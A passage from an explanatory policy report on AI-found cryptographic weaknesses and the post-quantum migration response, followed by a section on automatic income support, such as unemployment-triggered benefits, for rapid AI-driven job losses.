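Here x is how long the information must stay secret, y is how long the replacement will take, and z is the time until someone can break the old system. Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 10 years, needs 4 years to replace its cryptography, and will face a working attack in 12 years. A record that a spy copies just before the hospital finishes should stay secret until year 14, but the spy can read it in year 12. Most planning assumed that z depended on progress in quantum engineering. If AI finds a mathematical shortcut, z can fall suddenly, and replacing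 the cryptography cannot protect messages that someone has already copied.

### Anthropic's lattice results

Two sets of discoveries became public in the same week, and many people confused them. Anthropic published the first on 30 November, reporting that an internal Claude model had found a quantum method for attacking certain lattice problems. Several of the new post-quantum standards are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

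Anthropic had shared the work with outside cryptographers two weeks earlier, so an expert review appeared on the day of publication. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that using the method against the current standards would take vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are already far from practical. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers. Some of its other results strengthened the case for a less efficient kind of lattice cryptography.

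The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issues the standards, reached a similar conclusion, saying on 3 December that it "remains confident" in them (NIST, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to keep to their existing timetables, as reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026).

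The reviewers still expect the attack to improve soon. They recommend using the highest security level each application can support, and using hybrids, which combine two systems based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. They also want engineers to design products in which one system can quickly replace another, a property called cryptographic agility.

### The weaknesses the companies kept secret

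The other discoveries, which the companies have not published, concern cryptography in use now. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say that researchers at the two companies found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models and promptly reported them to the US government. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, and the companies say the public faces no immediate threat from them.

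*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes private talks that had been going on since the summer between AI companies and the US government. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics relevant to encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

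| Date in 2026 | Discoveries concerned | Event |
|---|---|---|
| From summer | Unpublished weaknesses | Companies begin private talks with the US government |
| 16 November | Lattice results | Anthropic shares its work with outside cryptographers |
| Weeks before 3 December | Unpublished weaknesses | The NSA reportedly asks OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research |
| 30 November | Lattice results | Anthropic publishes, and reviewers release their assessment |
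| 2 December | Unpublished weaknesses | US agencies reveal that the discoveries exist; eight technology companies urge a faster replacement |
| 3 December | Both | NIST defends its new standards; the NCSC confirms a separate discovery; the New York Times reports the request to pause |
| 5 December | Unpublished weaknesses | Anthropic and OpenAI issue their joint statement |
| 8 December | Unpublished weaknesses | The NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause |

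On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that the discoveries affected "some cryptography currently in use" but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum systems immediately. It also told them to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that protect ordinary websites (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, called for adoption "as soon as possible".

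Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists the discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice results. The NCSC advised urgent action and pointed organisations to the timetable it had already published.

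Nobody has officially said which systems are weak, whether an attacker would need a quantum computer or what an attack would cost. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. This secrecy protects people who have not yet replaced their cryptography, but it is hard to give useful advice without undermining it. Telling people what to replace first hints at where the weakness lies. Within days, outside experts were using the NSA's guidance to guess which systems were affected.

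In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that the authorities handled this badly. NIST's statement named no algorithms and did not appear to address the unpublished findings. Experts who had seen the findings were, as Soghoian understood it, sworn to secrecy. The public therefore had to rely on rumours and social media posts. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, for example, wrote that his company had been briefed and that it was "a big deal". Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, replied in effect that people were reading too much into the warnings, which described a strategic priority rather than an emergency.

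The authorities could have said more without helping an attacker. The lattice reviewers published a clear judgment of how severe the problem was. A similar panel with access to the secret findings could have told the public whether organisations had months or years to act, without naming any system.

### Ten years of preparation

The official advice was simple because replacements already existed. Inside Quantum Technology's *Time to Prepare US National Security Systems (NSS) for Quantum Computing Risks* notes that as early as 2015 the NSA was urging people to prepare for quantum computers and develop new algorithms.

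| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | NIST asks cryptographers to submit post-quantum systems |
| September 2022 | The NSA sets requirements for national security systems, aiming to finish by 2035 |
| August 2024 | NIST issues its first three standards |
| June 2026 | President Trump orders federal agencies to move faster |
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must meet the NSA's requirements |
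| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for key establishment in the most important civilian federal systems |
| 31 December 2031 | Deadline for digital signatures in the same systems |

NIST took seven years and eight months to go from its call for proposals to its first standards, and most of that time went into trying to break the candidates. If it had started in December 2026, after the companies' warning, the same process would have ended in August 2034. Dustin Moody, who leads the work, said in *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) that NIST had removed at least one algorithm in every round of evaluation because of newly discovered flaws. One candidate, SIKE, survived until 2022, when researchers broke it with an ordinary computer. A government that had chosen a replacement in a hurry could easily have chosen SIKE.

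AI may shorten this testing in future, since a model that is good at finding weaknesses can examine both proposed and old standards. Anthropic's lattice work examined both. The reviewers want companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into attacking them, because a long, unsuccessful attack is evidence that a system is sound.

The preparation was also partly lucky. Governments were preparing for quantum computers rather than AI that could do new mathematics, but the companies say the new standards do not share the weaknesses they found. If the standards had shared them, years of work would have been far less useful. NIST tried to reduce that risk by supporting several algorithms, and the reviewers want it to add more that rely on different mathematics.

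With replacements ready, companies that control their own software could bring their deadlines forward quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, and their critical systems sooner. Cloudflare brought its target forward from 2029 to 2027, according to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). From 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will no longer trust ECDSA P-256, a common type of key, when the organisations that vouch for websites use it. Visitors to a site that still depends on such a key will see a full-page warning, which gives the site's owner a strong reason to act.

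### The systems that will move last

Some of the replacement has already happened without most people noticing. In October 2025, Cloudflare reported that more than half of the human web traffic it handled used post-quantum key establishment. Browser makers and a few large network companies were able to do this mostly through automatic updates.

Signatures are much further behind. Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to a large share of websites, aims to offer quantum-resistant ones from February 2027. Browsers, websites and certificate issuers all have to support a new signature before anyone can stop accepting the old one.

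Web traffic is also a poor guide to the rest of the economy. CipherWatch's *NSA's January 2027 PQC Deadline Is Nine Months Away* (2026) estimated in April that most organisations had not yet listed where they use cryptography, let alone begun to replace it. Neither the American nor the British government appears to publish the share of its systems that have moved to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA must send the president a report on national security systems by 19 December, but it is not required to publish it.

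Compiling the list is difficult because cryptography is often buried inside products. A hospital may know it owns 40 scanners but not which signature each one checks before an update, and the manufacturer may have gone out of business. The White House's June order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), addresses this by requiring guidance on a "cryptographic bill of materials", a machine-readable list of the cryptography in a product. That guidance is due by 19 March 2027, four days after Chrome's cut-off.

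Satellites, industrial controllers and weapons take even longer to upgrade. The old cryptography may be built into a chip that nobody can update remotely, or the system may have to keep communicating with older equipment. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* quotes the NSA's estimate that new cryptography can take "20 years or more" to reach every national security system. *Unraveling the Pentagon’s quantum problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November, American defence agencies were starting their work by spreading awareness of the problem.

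The federal deadlines leave out many systems. The June order requires action from agencies and proposes new rules for their contractors, but it offers private operators of power grids and hospitals only help with planning. Even the agencies' work depends on available funding. Under Britain's 2025 timetable, organisations should finish planning by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and complete the work by 2035.

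NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring old systems, but a deadline that is too early is also dangerous. Soghoian fears a rushed version of the Year 2000 repairs, for which companies had years to plan and test changes to how computers stored dates. A mistake in replacing cryptography can lock out legitimate users as effectively as an attack. Hybrids, which combine an old system with a new one, reduce another risk of moving quickly, because the old system still offers protection if the new one has a flaw.

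### Whether to pause the research

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the request came before rumours about broken encryption began to spread online. VandeHei also reports a request to pause but could not establish whether every company complied. The NSA denied on 8 December that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

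Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption. Each new result would make a theft more damaging, and replacing the vulnerable encryption will take years. On this view, American companies should not develop attacks faster than defenders can replace the encryption those attacks would break.

The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser argued in Fortune that companies should disclose such findings carefully but not slow the research. A discovery may not stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and a pause would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. If they found them while American researchers were waiting, defenders might not know that they had to hurry.

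Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument in their joint statement and announced no pause. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models, and they are adding safeguards against using their models to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Continuing the research while keeping the results secret addresses part of the NSA's concern but does not remove the risk of theft.

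How much a pause could achieve depends on American companies' lead. Epoch AI estimated their lead over open-weight models in cybersecurity at six to seven months, but did not measure the mathematical ability needed here. A pause of that length could give Anthropic and OpenAI enough time for the move they plan for their own systems. It would hardly help a federal agency with a 2030 deadline, and an undetected theft could make the pause useless sooner. Goldwasser's case is therefore stronger for research that finds and measures weaknesses than for work that turns a known weakness into a practical attack. The case for restraint is stronger for that second kind of work, because defenders can start replacing a system before anyone has built a tool to break it.

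The choice of supervisor also matters because the NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so it can benefit from a weakness that other countries have not repaired. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, which only people with access to classified information can answer. Soghoian also wants people outside the intelligence agencies to take part in decisions to keep such flaws secret. The companies could reduce suspicion by setting a date for publishing the details, as software researchers often do when they report a flaw, but they have not announced one. VandeHei views the cooperation between companies and government more favourably, calling it "smart, proactive thinking".

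### Ordinary attacks, more often

Most attackers do not need to break cryptography, because they can steal a password or use a known flaw that nobody has fixed. Such attacks have increased sharply with AI. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access to commercial models.

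Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven in the spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the reports alone cannot show how many. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.

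The NCSC found that attackers were using the same methods as before, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently. It concluded that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This includes installing updates promptly, requiring a second proof of identity at login and removing old accounts. Organisations have known about these measures for years, so the increase points more to a shortage of staff, money or attention than of solutions.

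The same small team often has to install security updates and replace vulnerable cryptography. A hospital with three IT staff should usually fix a flaw that attackers are using this week before it replaces a cryptographic system that nobody is known to have broken in practice. A government that sets earlier deadlines for post-quantum cryptography without paying for more staff could therefore leave such a hospital less safe in the short term.

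## Income support for sudden job losses

AI could also displace workers faster than public systems can support them. If millions of office workers lost their jobs within a few months, a government would have to notice, decide what to pay and get the money to the right people. The United States faced a similar task in 2020, when Covid-19 closed much of its economy. Some payments arrived in two weeks, but many unemployed people waited much longer.

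### Employment in late 2026

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports official statistics showing that the US unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November. But employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The rate fell because people left the labour force, meaning they were neither working nor looking for work. The labour force has shrunk by a million people in a year. These statistics do not show why, and retirement and lower immigration could explain much of the decline.

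Employers' explanations suggest that AI's direct effect is growing but small. Companies announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November, 41% fewer than a year earlier (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 142,393 of these to AI (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026), which is less than 0.1% of American jobs. In November, they attributed 28% of the cuts to AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). These figures are only a rough guide, because a company may prefer to blame AI for layoffs that result from weak sales.

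The clearest sign that AI is affecting employment is among young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in less exposed ones. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

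Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI is responsible. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used. Lambert and Schindler, whom *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites, found that remote work explains the fall in entry-level hiring better than AI does. The two explanations are hard to separate because AI can also do many of the jobs that people can do from home. Brynjolfsson's team still found a gap after allowing for remote work, so AI probably accounts for some of it.

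The gap has opened mainly because companies are hiring fewer young people, not because they are dismissing more of them. American unemployment insurance generally pays only people who have recently earned wages, so a graduate who never gets a first job usually receives nothing. The unemployment rate for new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University.

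### Scenarios for 2030

In September, Anthropic's economists published three scenarios for the US economy in *What will our economic future look like?*, without saying how likely each one was. The last column below is GDP multiplied by workers' share of it.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Workers' share | Workers' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% ($34.1 trillion) | 59.4% | $20.3 trillion |
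| Substantial | +8.3% ($36.3 trillion) | 56.1% | $20.4 trillion |
| Extreme | +32.4% ($44.4 trillion) | 45.2% | $20.1 trillion |

In the most extreme of the three scenarios, AI does nearly all knowledge work by itself and unemployment reaches 11.9%. Knowledge workers' wages fall by more than 10% compared with an economy without AI, while other workers' wages rise. Workers as a group earn about the same in all three scenarios, so almost all the extra income in the extreme scenario goes to the owners of capital.

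Some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment. But the model could understate unemployment. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) points out that it leaves out recessions and the possibility that people who lose their jobs to AI spend less, which leads to layoffs elsewhere.

The economist Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who also reviewed Anthropic's draft, expects much less. He estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 0.55% over a decade (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). By itself, that would add about $165 billion a year to a $30 trillion economy. The estimate comes from a 2024 paper, which assumed that companies would find AI profitable for only about 5% of tasks within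 ten years. AI agents have since improved enough that this share looks low, although economists still dispute how fast companies will adopt them.

### Why the speed of job losses matters

Even if AI eventually replaced the same number of workers, it would do more damage by replacing them quickly. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models displaced workers as a queue for retraining, which needs teachers, places and time:

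workers who finish per year = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

Here U is the number of workers in the queue, Z is the most workers the system can retrain in a year, and ρ is the rate at which each worker would finish retraining if there were no queue. When the queue is short, almost everyone finishes at rate ρ. If ρU is three times Z, each worker finishes at about 32% of that rate. Some workers give up and leave the labour force, for example by retiring early or claiming disability benefits.

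Levy Yeyati compares two transitions in which companies replace the same amount of labour. In the slower one, AI takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual adoption, and 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good. In the faster one, it takes 4.4 years, and 26% leave. The exact percentages depend on assumptions about retraining capacity, but it is plausible that more workers would give up if jobs disappeared faster than people could be retrained. Income support could help by letting people afford to wait for retraining.

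### What happened in 2020

President Trump signed the CARES Act on 27 March 2020, two weeks after declaring a national emergency. It gave most adults a direct payment of up to $1,200. The tax authority already had many people's bank details, so the first payments arrived around 11 April. By early June it had sent about 159 million payments. Congress approved a second round that December, and payments began two days after Trump signed the law.

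The direct payments were less reliable for people whose incomes were too low to require a tax return. In September 2020 the tax authority wrote to about nine million people who might have missed a payment. It had also sent nearly 1.1 million payments, worth about $1.4 billion, to people who had died.

Unemployment insurance was much slower. Each state runs its own system, and before the pandemic the whole country had never recorded 700,000 new claims in a week. At the end of March 2020 it recorded more than six million. The Labor Department's inspector general later calculated how long the average state took, after the law passed, to start each new payment:

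| New payment | Average time to start |
|---|---|
| An extra $600 a week | 25 days |
| Benefits for self-employed people and others not usually covered | 38 days |
| Extra weeks for people whose benefits had run out | 50 days |

Individual claimants often waited longer. In June, only about half of first payments arrived within three weeks. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, found in an April survey that for every ten people who had filed a claim, three or four more had tried to apply but could not get through. Another two had not tried because the process seemed too difficult.

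Many states ran their unemployment systems on old mainframes, and New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Some members of Congress had wanted to replace each worker's lost wages exactly, but the states' computers could not easily calculate a different supplement for everyone, so Congress chose a flat $600, roughly the difference between the average wage and the average benefit. About three-quarters of eligible workers could therefore receive more than they had earned.

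The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated that states also paid $100–135 billion to fraudulent claimants, or 11–15% of all unemployment benefits during the pandemic. The programme for self-employed people was especially vulnerable because applicants at first needed little proof of their earnings.

The direct payments were faster and more accurate mainly because the government already held the information it needed. Unemployment offices had to check people's eligibility during the emergency, using software that was hard to change. In 2021, Congress provided $2 billion to improve these systems, but it took back half in 2023. Many states still use old systems, according to Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026).

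### Payments that rise by rule

An automatic stabiliser is a tax or payment that changes with the economy under rules already in law. Ordinary unemployment insurance is one, because spending on it rises whenever more people lose their jobs. The $600 supplement was not, because Congress had given it a fixed end date. It ended on schedule in July 2020, when unemployment was still above 10%, and Congress did not agree on a $300-a-week replacement until late December.

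A rule would probably help even more with AI than it would have in the pandemic. Everyone could see the shops close in March 2020, so Congress quickly agreed that there was an emergency. If insurers, call centres and software companies each cut staff over six months, politicians could spend most of that time arguing about whether anything unusual was happening.

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a suitable trigger in 2019. It takes the average unemployment rate over three months and compares it with the lowest such average in the previous year. If the difference is at least half a percentage point, payments begin. Suppose the law used this trigger to add $400 a week to unemployment benefits, and unemployment rose from a steady 4.0% to 4.5% in January 2027 and 5.0% in February:

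(4.0 + 4.5 + 5.0) ÷ 3 = 4.5%, which is 0.5 points above 4.0%

The government would publish February's figure on about 5 March. If states had their software ready, the extra money could arrive two weeks later, on 19 March. Without the rule, Congress might take eight weeks to pass a law and states another 38 days to start paying, so the money would arrive on 7 June. By then, an unemployed worker would have received about $4,600 less than under the rule. Congress could backdate the payments, as it did for some in 2020, but the worker may need the money for rent before June.

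Even with the rule, someone who lost a job on 1 January would wait 11 weeks for the supplement. A trigger based on new benefit claims, which the government publishes weekly, would respond sooner but give more false alarms.

Since 1970, the Extended Benefits programme in the United States has triggered longer unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high and rising. Under its standard test, the state's rate of insured unemployment must reach 5% and be at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour and the rate stayed at 8% for two years, it would no longer meet the second condition, and the extra weeks of benefits would stop. Insured unemployment also leaves out graduates who have never qualified for benefits. Canada goes further by adjusting both eligibility and the length of benefits to each region's unemployment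 rate.

These rules apply to job losses from any cause. No government appears to have enacted a trigger tied specifically to jobs lost to AI.

### Proposals for AI

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed better statistics on AI and jobs, tax incentives for companies that keep their workers, training grants and wage insurance. Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. For example, a programme that covered half the loss would pay $250 a week to someone whose weekly wage fell from $1,500 to $1,000. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, Amodei would consider a universal basic income, funded by taxes on the companies concerned or on capital gains.

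Anthropic published its framework with the essay and linked its measures to the unemployment rate:

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all citizens, wage insurance, training, incentives to keep workers |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits with an automatic national trigger; monthly payments to people who have used up their benefits or cannot find a first job |
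| Above past peaks | Lasting income support, perhaps including a basic income and new taxes |

Most of the measures in the first row would do little in a sudden crisis. Investment accounts take years to grow, and wage insurance helps only after someone has found another job. The measures in the second row suit a fast shock much better, and the monthly payments would reach young people whom unemployment insurance doesn't cover. At that level, Anthropic would also support rules to slow the pace of displacement, provided they applied to every company. Brookings reports that others have proposed taxing companies' use of AI or creating public wealth funds.

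A trigger based on unemployment alone could activate too late. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 people in the labour force are unemployed and another 70 lose their jobs. If all 70 looked for work, unemployment would rise to 11%. But if 18 of them stopped looking, close to the 26% who do so in Levy Yeyati's faster transition, the rate would be only 9.4% (92 ÷ 982), below a 10% trigger. Economists expect many people to stop looking. In a survey described in Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, the median economist predicted unemployment of only 5–6% in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly. Anthropic recommends watching labour force participation and wages too, but a law would have to specify how far they must fall to activate the trigger.

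### Cost, work incentives and false alarms

In Anthropic's extreme scenario, about 20 million Americans would be unemployed, and paying each of them an extra $400 a week would cost about $420 billion a year. The owners of capital would receive about $10 trillion more than in the modest scenario, so the government could cover the cost by taking about 4% of that difference in tax. This would require new taxes, because the United States taxes income from work more heavily than income from capital. If AI destroyed jobs without producing such growth, the government would have to borrow or cut other spending, and Anthropic admits that existing deficits could limit what the government can afford.

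Generous benefits might also discourage people from looking for work, especially if they pay more than a job. Anthropic cites research that found only small effects during the 2008–2009 recession and the pandemic. Jobs were scarce in both periods, so the effects may be larger when employers are hiring. Levy Yeyati cites studies in which longer unemployment insurance instead made people less likely to give up looking, with little effect on how quickly they found jobs. To limit any disincentive, states with modern computers could set each supplement below the worker's former wage, which many states could not do in 2020.

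For the first few months, it hardly matters if an ordinary recession sets off a trigger meant for displacement by AI, since laid-off workers need money for rent in either case. Requiring proof that AI was responsible would cause more trouble. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition, workers had to petition the Labor Department, which investigated the cause. Proving AI's role would be even harder, because AI can reduce hiring without layoffs and can cause layoffs at companies that do not use it.

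The cause of the job losses matters more when a government decides what to do next. Many jobs return after an ordinary recession, so subsidies that help employers keep their staff make sense. If AI has permanently replaced the work, the same subsidies could delay people's move to other jobs. A law could start income support payments automatically, whatever the cause, and require a review after six months, when officials would have better evidence about which jobs were coming back.

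A trigger can also go off without a recession, as Sahm's did in the summer of 2024, when unemployment rose partly because more people were looking for work. Under the rule in the example, unemployed people would have received an extra $400 a week while the economy was fairly healthy. That would have wasted some money, but much less than sending a payment to every household, because the supplement goes only to unemployed people.
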